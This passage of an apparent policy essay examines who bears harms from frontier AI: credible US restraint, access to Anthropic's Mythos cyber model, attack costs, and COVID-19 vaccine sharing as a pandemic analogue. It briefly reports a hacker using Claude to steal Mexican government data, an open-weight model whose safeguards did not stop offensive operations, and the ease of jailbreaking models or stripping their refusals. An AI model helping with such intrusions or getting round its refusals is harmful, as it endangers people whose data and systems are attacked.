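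The US can't prove its good intentions merely by making a sacrifice, because an aggressive US would be willing to sacrifice more than a peaceful one. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 100 to both, and that conquest would later be worth another 500 to the aggressive US. The peaceful US would give up as much as 100 to calm its rivals, but the aggressive one would give up as much as 600 and then attack. A penalty for breaking a promise not to attack would work, but it would have to exceed 500 and remain enforceable against a country far stronger than any other. Damage to America's reputation is unlikely to be enough.

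Patell and Guest suggest several ways to make the promise more credible, including writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the model specification, the document that sets out how a developer wants its AI to behave. Ideally, the AI would then refuse to help destroy another state, whoever gave the order. Current training can't guarantee this, and users regularly get models to do things their developers tried to prevent. Someone with access to a model's weights can also remove its refusals cheaply.

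An outsider would have to verify that the models it knows about have these limits, that nobody has since removed them, and that there are no secret models without them. Ruling out secret models might require tracking most of the computing power in the US. Even if a model's limits worked perfectly, it might contribute to a general invention that soldiers could later use without the model.

The dispute over Claude suggests how hard the checking would be. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that after deployment the company can neither see directly how the Pentagon uses its models nor enforce the usage policy. If the developer can't monitor its own customer, a foreign government is unlikely to do better without intrusive inspections.

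The US government has also shown that it may regard limits inside a model as a defect. In September 2026 the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude from Pentagon systems. It held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as "manipulating" the product under a federal supply-chain law, whatever the motive (The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" such manipulation could block tasks it considered necessary. The California court had ruled for Anthropic a month earlier, under a different law. A government could still demand sovereignty limits for itself, but a supplier that tried to impose them might lose the contract.

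Limits built into hardware would be harder to remove than limits trained into a model. Engineers have proposed chips that block certain kinds of AI from running, though these may take several years to develop. Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, which would need a reliable way to recognise one. The easiest measure for outsiders to check may be a form of escrow, in which the US keeps many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and uses them remotely. The host could count the chips, and could seize or destroy them if the US broke its promise. But a US strong enough to conquer its rivals might also be able to take the chips back. Patell and Guest also think it very unlikely that the US government would accept anything like this today.

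Institutional checks are more familiar. Congress could require its approval before a first strike, tighten the rules on covert action or end the secrecy waivers that let the Pentagon tell only a few legislators about some weapons programmes. Foreigners can read a new law, which makes it easier to verify than a model's training, but a later Congress can repeal it and a president can interpret it narrowly. A law may also leave out short operations. One proposed war-powers bill covered only combat operations lasting, or expected by the president to last, more than a week, whereas the capture of Maduro and his transfer to New York took place within a day.

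Several weak measures together might still be useful, because an adversary that is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether the US would abuse it, may need only a little reassurance to decide against a preventive war. But this applies only to adversaries that could start a costly war. Most non-members can't, so the US has no comparable reason to reassure them. The restraint that Patell and Guest describe also covers only threats to a state's existence. A leading state could take an oilfield or remove a president without breaking its promise, as long as it left the country otherwise intact.

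## Cyberattacks, and who received the defensive tools first

Most people who break into a weak country's computers are criminals or spies, not governments trying to force concessions from it. They rely on vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in software that let an outsider steal data or take over a machine. An AI model that finds vulnerabilities helps attackers exploit them and defenders repair them, so a country's security depends heavily on whether its defenders get the model before attackers do.

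In April 2026, Anthropic had to choose who would receive its defensive tools first. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing rather than putting the model on general sale. A consortium would face the same choice with each new model, and Glasswing is the best evidence so far of how a developer makes it.

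### The first fifty organisations

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, all with headquarters in the US: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other, unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered the participants up to $100 million of free use in total.

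Only the US and UK governments had access to Mythos before June, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian computing association ACS. In April, POLITICO asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about their contact with Anthropic. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was discussing Mythos with the company, and it had not been able to test the model. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, which recounts the survey, attributes much of this limited access to weak institutions. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and had already tested at least 16 models, so it had something to offer a developer. The EU's AI Office has more staff in total but had struggled to fill key posts.

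Diplomacy may also have affected who got access. In May, Semafor wrote that Anthropic had denied EU regulators access, while three Japanese banks had reportedly obtained it after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. The timing doesn't prove that the meeting led to the banks' access.

Wealth and good organisation did not guarantee access to the model. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament on 5 May that the government had no access and knew of no local bank that did. It was judging the risk from published tests and information from partners who had the model. In South Africa, Capitec, the country's largest retail bank by customer numbers, had applied for access and was in talks with Anthropic in April, but TechCentral found that most of the big banks were not in the programme. Capitec's chief executive still approved of the restriction, because defenders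 usually get new tools at about the same time as attackers and this time had them first.

### Sixteen countries

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It declined to name them, but the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*, citing a person familiar with the matter, lists 14 new countries: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. With the US and the UK, that makes 16 countries, none of them in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia.

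The list could be incomplete, but probably not by much. One new participant, the security company Okta, is American, so the 14 countries and the US make 15. The newspaper also names NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, although the agency's terms of access were apparently still being negotiated, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*.

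All nine founders MacAskill proposes for his consortium are among the 16 countries. The other seven are India and six European countries. Together the 16 have about 30% of the world's population and 55% of its output, but without India the population share drops to about 12%. Even 12% overstates access, because a country's hospitals and ministries may not have the model even if a few of its organisations do.

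According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company selected partners because "a successful attack on their codebase could be catastrophic". For most of them, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Partners must also meet Anthropic's security requirements.

The criterion is impartial about nationality, since it counts everyone who depends on the software, wherever they live. But it favours systems with many users. A system that serves a single country can reach the threshold of 100 million people only in the sixteen or so most populous countries, so Kenya's power grid would fail the test even if Kenyans badly needed it protected.

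Scale alone can't explain the list. New Zealand has about 5 million people, so its participants must either serve many customers abroad or have been admitted despite their small scale. Brazil's instant-payment system, Pix, has well over 100 million users, but Brazil is not on the list. Anthropic says it prepared the expansion in close collaboration with its existing partners, the security industry, maintainers of open-source software and the US government. Any of these groups might have steered the choice towards familiar countries. Organisations elsewhere might also have failed the security requirements or never applied.

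### From invitation to application

On 6 October, Anthropic opened the same class of model to applicants through an enlarged Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the lowest level covers most defensive work, such as analysing malicious software and checking whether a vulnerability is real. Individuals as well as organisations can apply, and the company aims to answer within two days. The highest level is for teams that have permission to test critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers, by attacking them. Anthropic reviews applications for this level with the US government and sets no target time for a decision. Existing Glasswing members move to this level automatically.

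A Brazilian hospital could in principle get a Mythos model within days, six months after the first partners did. It would need a paid account, proof of identity and certain security controls, and Anthropic would have to offer its service in the country. Mbaya (2026), in *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party*, writes that the more than 100 million people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo could not officially use any Claude model until that September. A foreign utility that wants the highest level of access needs to satisfy the US government as well as Anthropic, an uncomfortable position after the June order that cut off foreign users.

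Competition made exclusion less harmful than it might have been. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a few weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the British institute's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos. OpenAI also gave access to a larger group of trusted partners, and offered the EU its latest model after Anthropic had refused.

### What an attack costs

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, published estimates of how much attackers would have to pay. Its paper *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a complete attack uses about 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that AI companies count to measure use.

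| Model | Estimated cost of one attack |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | $5,000–10,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5, GPT-5.5 | about $1,000–2,000 |
| Cheaper models, such as Grok or DeepSeek | as little as $50–100 |

Mythos cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so an attack using it would cost $5,000 if a quarter of the tokens were output and $10,000 if three quarters were.

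These are costs per attempt, so they can't be compared directly. For example, a $100 attempt that works 1% of the time and a $7,500 attempt that works 75% of the time both cost an average of $10,000 per success. An attacker also has other expenses, such as the cost of turning stolen data into money.

Even so, cheaper attempts change who is worth attacking. If a criminal gang thinks a small hospital in a poor country would pay a $20,000 ransom, and that an attack has a 5% chance of working, an attempt is worth $1,000 on average. The gang will attack the hospital if an attempt costs $100, but not if it costs $5,000. A large American bank would be worth attacking at either cost. Falling costs therefore take away the small protection that being poor gave some targets. This is an inference from incentives, and nobody has yet measured such a shift in victims.

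Open-weight models make attackers harder to stop, because no company can monitor how attackers use them or close their accounts. Kimi K3, the open-weight model that the British and American testing institutes assessed in July, completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the same attack, and that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. They conclude that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can break into a weakly defended network without human help.

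K3 scored 32% on the 41 harder tasks, which involved recent flaws in browser software, although it never took full control of a program. The best earlier open-weight model scored 24%. K3's score is imprecise because it comes from one benchmark.

A defensive lead can be short. Mythos, announced on 7 April, was the first model to finish the simulated network attack. Less than four months later, by 27 July, K3's developer planned to publish K3's weights. Organisations that joined Glasswing on 2 June had a lead of about eight weeks, and a bank in Lagos or Lima that was waiting for general access had none. The lead lasted longer for well-maintained software, where K3 did much worse.

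### Why defence costs more in some places

Aldasoro and colleagues think cheaper tools could favour attackers even if both sides adopt them equally fast, because a defender has to protect every system all the time and an attacker needs only one way in.

After defenders find a vulnerability, someone still has to confirm that it is real, tell the software's maker, write a repair (a patch) and install it on every affected machine without breaking anything. Anthropic now describes these steps, rather than discovery, as the bottleneck.

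Researchers published about 10 critical vulnerabilities a day between 2022 and 2025, and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. For an organisation that uses a tenth of the affected products, that would be a rise from one a day to two. A team able to install one and a half patches a day would have kept up before, but at the new rate it would have a backlog of about 45 after three months. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that AI isn't the only possible reason for the increase, since the software industry and the number of security researchers are growing too.

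Organisations differ enormously in how well they can cope with cyberattacks. Standard Bank in South Africa told TechCentral that it employs over 350 security professionals, while many small firms in wealthy Singapore don't have a dedicated IT team, according to MDDI. Country averages hide much of this variation, but the IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) warns that emerging and developing economies may be disproportionately exposed, because attackers look for weak defences and these countries often have fewer resources. This reasoning is sound, but the IMF doesn't establish that these countries are more exposed or estimate by how much.

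A new patch can even leave slow organisations worse off for a time, because attackers can work out what it repaired and look for machines that still lack it. Capitec's chief executive said that banks used to have months to install patches, then weeks, and that the period is still shrinking. If Glasswing's partners find a hundred flaws that no criminal knew about and patches are released, a company that updates overnight is safer, but a ministry that updates once a year has a hundred publicly known weaknesses until its next update.

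Early warning helps, and some outsiders get it. In May, Anthropic planned to brief the Financial Stability Board, a group of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, on the weaknesses Mythos had found. TechCentral's *Anthropic to brief financial regulators on Mythos AI risk* (2026) notes that South Africa is a member. Brazil, Mexico and Indonesia are too, but none of the world's poorest countries is. Outsiders get less funding than warning. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that Anthropic has committed up to $15 million to help close gaps in cybersecurity funding, but the money is for state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the US.

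### The theft of Mexican government data

Mexico has no frontier developer and is on neither MacAskill's list of founders nor the Financial Times' list of countries with access to Mythos. In February 2026, the Israeli company Gambit Security reported that a hacker had used Claude to help steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government bodies over roughly a month starting in December 2025. The data reportedly included tax and voter records and government employees' login details.

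The true extent is uncertain because Gambit sells security products and some of the organizations it named said they had found no breach. Its figure of 195 million taxpayer records is well above Mexico's population of about 130 million, so it presumably includes companies, duplicates or people who have died.

If the account is broadly right, the harm fell almost entirely on Mexicans. People whose records leak face a higher risk of fraud and identity theft for years, because they can't change their date of birth the way they can change a password. The Mexican state has to pay for investigations and repairs. Anthropic banned the accounts involved and suffered some embarrassment, but the US and its allies lost practically nothing.

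The theft involved a model anyone could buy and happened months before Anthropic announced Mythos. It therefore doesn't show what the strongest models can do, and access to Mythos might not have prevented it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. If that also holds for most attacks on poorer states, those states need more security staff at least as urgently as they need the best model.

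### Repairs that reach everyone

People everywhere use much of the same software, which is the strongest reason to doubt that cyberattacks are an exported harm. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. It also found a way for an ordinary user to take complete control of a machine running Linux, which most of the world's servers use. The maintainers fixed all of these flaws, and the fixes are free to anyone. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the number of security bugs fixed each month in the Firefox browser rose sixfold, and anyone who updates Firefox gets the same protection, whether they live in Kinshasa or New York.

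Members have ample reason to pay for such repairs, even if they care only about their own losses. Suppose criminals could cause $1 billion in losses worldwide by exploiting a browser flaw that would cost $1 million to find and fix. If the nine founders would bear 43% of those losses, in line with their share of world output, the repair is worth $430 million to them. Outsiders would avoid the other $570 million in losses without paying anything.

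A consortium might do better than private companies at finding and repairing flaws in shared software. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that a firm which finds such a flaw captures only part of the benefit, so it will probably look for too few. If a company bears 0.05% of the loss in the example, the repair is worth $500,000 to it, so it won't spend the $1 million that the founders together would. Companies do fund some shared repairs. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups in April. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a $35 million fund that Anthropic announced in August, which gives open-source developers credits for using Claude.

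The list of 16 countries understates how many people benefit, because most of the organisations added in June provide critical infrastructure to many countries besides their own. Samsung, for instance, sells phones across Africa and Latin America, and banks almost everywhere use the payments network SWIFT. If either company finds and repairs a flaw, its customers outside the 16 countries are safer too.

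Attacks also spread back to rich countries. In the IMF note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) worry less about new kinds of attack than about how far and fast an attack could spread through shared technology and service providers. If many banks use the same cloud company, one flaw could disable them all at once, and the resulting loss of confidence could spread to banks that were never attacked.

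This return route has limits, as the 2016 robbery of Bangladesh's central bank showed. Hackers sent fraudulent payment orders over SWIFT to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept some of its reserves, and moved $81 million to accounts in the Philippines. The attack went through the centre of the American financial system, yet Bangladesh bore most of the loss. The robbery did little direct damage to rich countries, but it alarmed other banks on the network, and SWIFT introduced mandatory security rules that better protected all its users.

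Selling other countries weaker protection can also harm the rich country that sells it. In the 1990s, the US classed strong encryption as a munition, so American companies sold deliberately weakened products abroad. The Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled* uses this case to show how institutions outside a trusted circle end up with worse tools. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers discovered that many websites, including some run by the US government, still supported the old export-grade encryption, which put American users at risk as well.

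### Software that the repairs miss

Whether outsiders benefit depends on what software they run and whether anyone still maintains it.

| Software | Do members have their own reason to repair it? | Does the repair reach non-members? |
|---|---|---|
| Current browsers, phones and operating systems | Yes, because they use it too | Usually, through automatic updates |
| Shared components inside other products, such as routers | Yes | Only if the product's maker passes it on and the owner installs it |
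| Products whose makers have stopped supporting them | Only while members still use them | Often no repair exists |
| Systems written for one foreign ministry, bank or utility | Almost none | Someone in that country has to find and fix the flaw |

The first row probably covers most personal computers and newer phones. The last two rows matter most for public services, which often run on old equipment and custom software because replacing them is expensive. People in poorer countries also tend to keep phones and computers longer, so more of their devices no longer receive updates.

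AI may make old software more dangerous. Companies that keep their source code secret have often relied on attackers being unable to understand the finished program. The Indian Express opinion column *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype* reports the view of Clément Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, that models can now analyse such programs directly. If so, old equipment in power stations and telephone networks has lost much of its protection. The IMF considers closed, specialised financial software harder to attack than open-source code, but it expects this advantage to erode quickly.

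Non-members can use other models to examine these systems instead of waiting for Mythos. The same column cites the security firm Aisle, which reported reproducing many of Mythos's published findings with smaller open-weight models, and a paper in which a coordinated group of open models found ten previously unknown flaws in Google Chrome. Aisle's result is weaker evidence, because checking a flaw that someone else has described is much easier than discovering it. Singapore is developing its own tools to avoid depending on any one supplier. A smaller state could rent an open model to examine its tax office's software, but it would still need programmers who understand that software well enough to repair it.

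### Deciding when to release a model

A defensive head start can also change whether members are willing to release a model to the public. Suppose release would gain members 10 units, but without preparation attackers would use the model to do 100 units of harm, 43 of them to members. Self-interested members would then hold the model back.

Now suppose members first use the model for six months to repair their own systems, which cuts their expected harm by 80%, to about 9. Shared patches also reach non-members and halve their expected harm, from 57 to about 28. Everyone is safer than after an unprepared release. But members now expect a gain of 10 from releasing the model and a harm of only 9, so they release it, and non-members suffer about 28 in harm that they would have avoided if members had kept holding the model back.

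| | Members' harm | Non-members' harm | Members' share | Do members release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No head start | 43 | 57 | 43% | No |
| Head start for members only | 9 | 28 | 24% | Yes |
| Head start for everyone | 9 | 11 | 45% | Yes |

In the last row, non-members get the same 80% reduction. Access alone would not be enough for this, because many of them would need help installing the patches. Wider access would also increase the number of people who could leak or misuse the model during the six months, which is the best argument for keeping the list short.

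This calculation assumes that members can prevent the harm by waiting. In 2026 waiting would not have prevented it for long, because other companies were only weeks or months behind Anthropic. If Anthropic had held Mythos back indefinitely, attackers would have used another company's model, so the head start was probably a net benefit even to countries that were not on the list. A consortium that had stopped its rivals would control the release date, so it would have much less excuse for releasing a model before outsiders were ready.

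## An engineered pandemic, judged by how COVID-19 vaccines were shared

In one of the most feared misuses of AI, someone follows a model's advice to create a dangerous virus and then releases it. The infection would probably reach every continent, but some might not get vaccines, hospital care or income support. Vaccines are harder to share than software patches, because someone has to manufacture every dose and only one person can use it.

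No AI-assisted pandemic has happened, so COVID-19 is the best available evidence of how governments would share vaccines in one. The way they share vaccines probably depends little on where a virus came from.

### How much AI helps a beginner

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, the largest public experiment on whether AI makes such a pandemic more likely. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked without guidance on five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All participants could use the internet, and 77 of them could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

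The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, which was not a significant difference. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, though, and tended to get further through the procedures. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to a considerable help.

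This null result is weak evidence against an effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. Trained biologists, however, might get more out of the same models because they can recognise wrong answers. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

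Developers have since released much more capable models. In their own assessments, including some that OpenAI and Anthropic published in early 2026, they report that these models perform strongly on tests of biological knowledge. Hong and colleagues argue that such tests may overstate how much a model helps a beginner in a real laboratory, but they warn against treating their trial as an estimate of the worst case.

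All this evidence concerns how likely a pandemic is. It doesn't help to estimate the members' share of the harm.

### Who got vaccinated, and when

The table compares low-income countries with richer ones at four dates in 2021. The June figures come from Fortune (2021) and the 6 October figures from a later Fortune article. The doses per 100 people come from *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* (Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2023), and the December figures come from *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022).

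| Date in 2021 | Measure | Low-income countries | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June | People with at least one dose | 0.8% | 20.9% worldwide |
| 1 October | Doses per 100 people | 3.6 | Just over 40 in lower-middle-income countries, over 100 in richer ones |
| 6 October | People with at least one dose | 2.3% | 46% worldwide |
| 8 December | People with a full course | 3.6% | 30% in lower-middle-income, 50% in upper-middle-income and 69% in high-income countries |

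The gap had narrowed by October 2022, when half the people in low- and lower-middle-income countries had completed a first course, compared with 77% in richer ones, according to Gozzi and colleagues. But only one in ten low-income countries had reached 40% coverage, the World Health Organization (WHO) target for the end of 2021.

Rich countries buying up the early supply was one cause among several. Some manufacturers didn't honour their contracts with COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, and its doses sometimes arrived close to their expiry date. India, one of the world's largest vaccine producers, suspended most exports in the spring of 2021 when its own epidemic surged. Some people who could have had a vaccine didn't want one.

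### Who died

Excess deaths are the deaths above the number that would be expected in normal times. They include people who died because hospitals were full, as well as people whose COVID-19 nobody diagnosed. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, put them at 14.8 million for 2020 and 2021, with an uncertainty interval from 13.2 to 16.6 million. PAHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, from the WHO's regional office for the Americas, divides a slightly earlier version of the total by income:

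| Countries | Share of world population | Share of excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| High-income | 16% | 15% |
| Upper-middle-income | about 34% | 28% |
| Lower-middle-income | about 42% | 53% |
| Low-income | 8% | 4% |

High-income countries' share of the deaths therefore almost exactly matched their share of the world's population. Lower-middle-income countries had a large share mostly because of India, which had an estimated 4.7 million excess deaths, almost a third of the world total. The other lower-middle-income countries had about 21% of the deaths and about 24% of the population.

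Several rich countries did badly. The United States had about 932,000 excess deaths, the fourth-highest number in the world. That was 6% of the global total, while the country has 4% of the world's population. Adding Germany's 122,000 brings the share to 7%. Britain also had one of the twenty highest tolls, and including it would bring the share for MacAskill's nine proposed founders to around 8%, close to their 9% of world population. But outcomes varied widely among the founders. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* finds that Japan and New Zealand had fewer deaths over the two years than past trends predicted.

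COVID-19 was far deadlier for old people than for young people, a difference hidden in these totals, which make it look like a shared harm. In New York City in early 2020, the virus killed about 0.06% of infected people aged 18 to 45 and 4.7% of those over 75, according to *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates derived from serological data vary with income* (Rickards and Kilpatrick, 2023). Poorer countries have far fewer old people. *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates* (Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues, 2020) used only age, sex and existing illnesses to predict that the virus would kill 0.11% of those it infected in western sub-Saharan Africa and 1.07% in the rich countries of Asia and the Pacific.

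That is a tenfold difference, yet the death rate per head in low-income countries was about half that of high-income countries. The comparison is rough because the regions don't match the income groups and infection rates varied, but it suggests that a person of a given age was often in more danger in a poor country. Ghisolfi and colleagues treat their predictions for poorer countries as lower bounds because they derived them from places with advanced hospitals.

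Comparing only children removes much of the effect of age. *The differential impact of pediatric COVID-19* reported 2.8 deaths per million children in low- and middle-income countries and 1.3 in high-income ones up to December 2020, before mass vaccination. But intensive care admissions were lower in the poorer countries, at 1.5 per million children compared with 18.8 in the richer ones. Poorer states also had less money to support people who stayed at home, which made long restrictions hard to sustain.

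An engineered virus might not spare the young, as COVID-19 mostly did. The 1918 influenza killed huge numbers of young adults. If a virus were as deadly at 25 as at 75, the poorest countries would lose the one advantage they had, their young populations, and would still have weaker hospitals.

### Deaths that nobody recorded

Governments reported only 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths for 2020 and 2021, little more than a third of the estimated excess. The missing deaths were concentrated in poorer countries, where many people die without a test or a death certificate. Watson and colleagues fitted their model once to reported deaths and once to excess deaths, up to 8 December 2021:

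| | Based on reported deaths | Based on excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in high-income countries | 1.96 million | 2.50 million |
| Deaths in low-income countries | 37,000 | 1.09 million |
| High-income countries' share of all deaths | 36% | 14% |

The low-income figure is thirty times higher on the second measure. An official who relied on reported deaths would conclude that rich countries had suffered far more than their share and might see little reason to send vaccines elsewhere.

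Estimating excess deaths also requires good records. Monthly national data covered only 100 of the WHO's 194 member states and just 6 of the 47 in its Africa region. For most of the others, Msemburi and colleagues used factors such as test results, temperature and diabetes rates to predict deaths. The global total is fairly reliable, and a rival estimate in *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* is 15.9 million. The 4% figure for low-income countries is much less certain.

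### How vaccines changed the distribution

Watson and colleagues estimated how many deaths COVID-19 vaccines prevented in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021. They used the deaths in each place to infer how fast the virus was spreading over time, then simulated the same epidemic without vaccines and counted the additional deaths.

Based on excess deaths, vaccines prevented an estimated 19.8 million deaths (95% credible interval 19.1 to 20.4 million), or 63% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred during the year. About 8 million of the people saved lived in high-income countries and 180,000 in low-income ones.

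Adding the prevented deaths back to the actual ones gives the distribution without vaccines:

| Countries (without China) | Share of population | Share of deaths without vaccines | Actual share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 19% | 28% | 14% |
| Upper-middle-income | 18% | 24% | 26% |
| Lower-middle-income | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| Low-income | 10% | 3% | 6% |

On these figures, vaccination halved the rich countries' share of deaths. Without it, their older populations would have suffered a share of deaths well above their share of the world's population, and these countries would have had every reason to prevent COVID-19.

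The model probably exaggerates this change. It assumes that people would have behaved the same way without vaccines, although Britain, for example, lifted its restrictions largely because so many people had been vaccinated. Without vaccines, Britain would presumably have kept some restrictions and avoided some of the deaths in the model. The narrow credible interval doesn't reflect this uncertainty or the choice of data, which matters most for the poorest countries. Using reported deaths instead of excess deaths lowers the estimate of lives saved by vaccines in low-income countries from 180,000 to 20,000.

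The timing of the deaths also suggests that vaccines changed which regions suffered most. Relative to normal mortality, excess deaths peaked in Europe at the end of 2020 and in the Americas in January 2021, before most people there could get a vaccine. They peaked in the WHO's South-East Asia region, which includes India, in mid-2021, when more than twice as many people died there as expected.

Watson and colleagues then estimated how many deaths resulted from missing two international vaccination targets. COVAX had aimed to vaccinate 20% of people in the poorer countries it served by the end of 2021. If every country had reached that target, about 157,000 more people would have survived, over half of them in low-income countries. Reaching the WHO's target of 40% in every country would have saved about 599,000 lives, including 200,000 in low-income countries, which would have more than doubled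 the number of lives that vaccines saved there.

The figure of 599,000 is only about 5% of the roughly 11.6 million deaths in the model that year, partly because the targets were modest. Gozzi and colleagues modelled 20 poorer countries and found that vaccinating at the American rate would have prevented 54% to 94% of their COVID-19 deaths up to October 2021, depending on the country. Starting on the same day as the US, with no additional doses, would have prevented 6% to 50%.

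### What sharing would have cost rich countries

Giving poorer countries the American vaccination rate would have required far more vaccine than existed. *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) keeps the supply of doses fixed and estimates what would have happened if countries had divided it differently. The model covers 152 countries, each with its own age structure and patterns of social contact. In the most generous scenario, countries pool all doses from the start of 2021 and divide them according to how many people in each country are still unvaccinated. In other scenarios, a country starts sharing only after offering two doses to everyone over 65, everyone over 40, or everyone eligible.

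Full sharing would have prevented about 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021, or 13% of the total in the model. Deaths would have fallen by 39% in low-income countries and 25% in lower-middle-income ones, but risen by 22% in high-income countries. If countries with older populations had been given more doses, deaths would have risen by 16% instead of 22% in high-income countries, and fallen by 30% instead of 39% in low-income ones. Waiting to share until everyone over 40 had been offered two doses would have achieved much less, because the virus had infected many people in poorer countries by then.

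Those figures assume that people in rich countries wouldn't have become more careful as infections rose. When the researchers modeled rich countries relaxing restrictions more slowly, full sharing cut the global death rate from 133 to 84 per 100,000, or roughly 3.6 million fewer deaths. They conclude that distributing vaccines by need can benefit everyone, including the countries that give them away.

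This depends heavily on how the model handles new variants. In the model, more infectious variants appear once a certain fraction of the world has been infected, following the pattern of the actual pandemic. If sharing keeps that fraction below about 35%, the Delta variant never arises. The earliest known samples of Delta come from India in October 2020, two months before mass vaccination began anywhere, so sharing might have slowed Delta's spread but could hardly have prevented its appearance. The estimate of 1.3 million also depends on this assumption, because it includes some benefit from slower variants.

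A government that cares only about its own citizens and shares vaccines early must accept either more deaths at home or longer restrictions, in return for a benefit that may not arrive. It may also have little reason to pay for more factories once it has enough vaccine for its own people. Moore and colleagues suggest this is one reason production didn't grow faster.

### What comes back to members

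New variants are one way the harm could return to consortium members. Omicron, which appeared in November 2021, spread quickly even in countries where most people had been vaccinated. Vaccinating poorer countries reduces this risk for members but does not remove it, because variants can emerge anywhere that many people are infected. Scientists first detected the Alpha variant in Britain, for example.

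Lost trade is the other main route. Factories in rich countries rely on foreign parts and customers, so they lose business when an epidemic closes ports and shops abroad. According to *Estimates of the Global Burden of COVID-19*, each dollar advanced economies spent on vaccinating less advanced ones prevented an estimated $28 of economic losses in the advanced economies and $29 in the others. By this measure, members would bear about half of the economic harm from leaving the rest of the world unvaccinated. The estimate needs some caution because the paper's abstract also gives 17 million excess deaths by December 2020. That is almost four times the WHO's figure for 2020, so the date is presumably a mistake.

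If the return was close to $28, rich countries acted against their own interests by waiting. In June 2021 the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, promised a billion doses over the next year. According to ONE Campaign's *COVID-19 response*, sharing increased substantially only that August, after rich countries had vaccinated much of their own populations. They eventually promised over 2.7 billion doses and had delivered 1.6 billion by August 2022, when demand for shared doses had dried up.

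The return may have failed to persuade them because it was spread over all advanced economies. A country with 3% of their combined output would get back only about 84 cents of each dollar it spent. A consortium that paid as a group would capture much more of the benefit, so in this respect it might protect outsiders better than its members would separately. Money also wasn't the main constraint in early 2021, when there weren't enough doses to buy. *How enlightened self-interest guided global vaccine sharing benefits all* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explores how self-interest could motivate donors to share, but a government will probably vaccinate its own pensioners before foreign nurses, even if a model predicts that sharing would benefit its country the following year.

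### If members could vaccinate themselves faster

COVID-19 suggests that the first wave of an engineered pandemic would largely harm states inside and outside the consortium alike, but that part of the later harm would fall mainly on states outside it. The size of that part would depend mainly on how long each group of states waited for protection.

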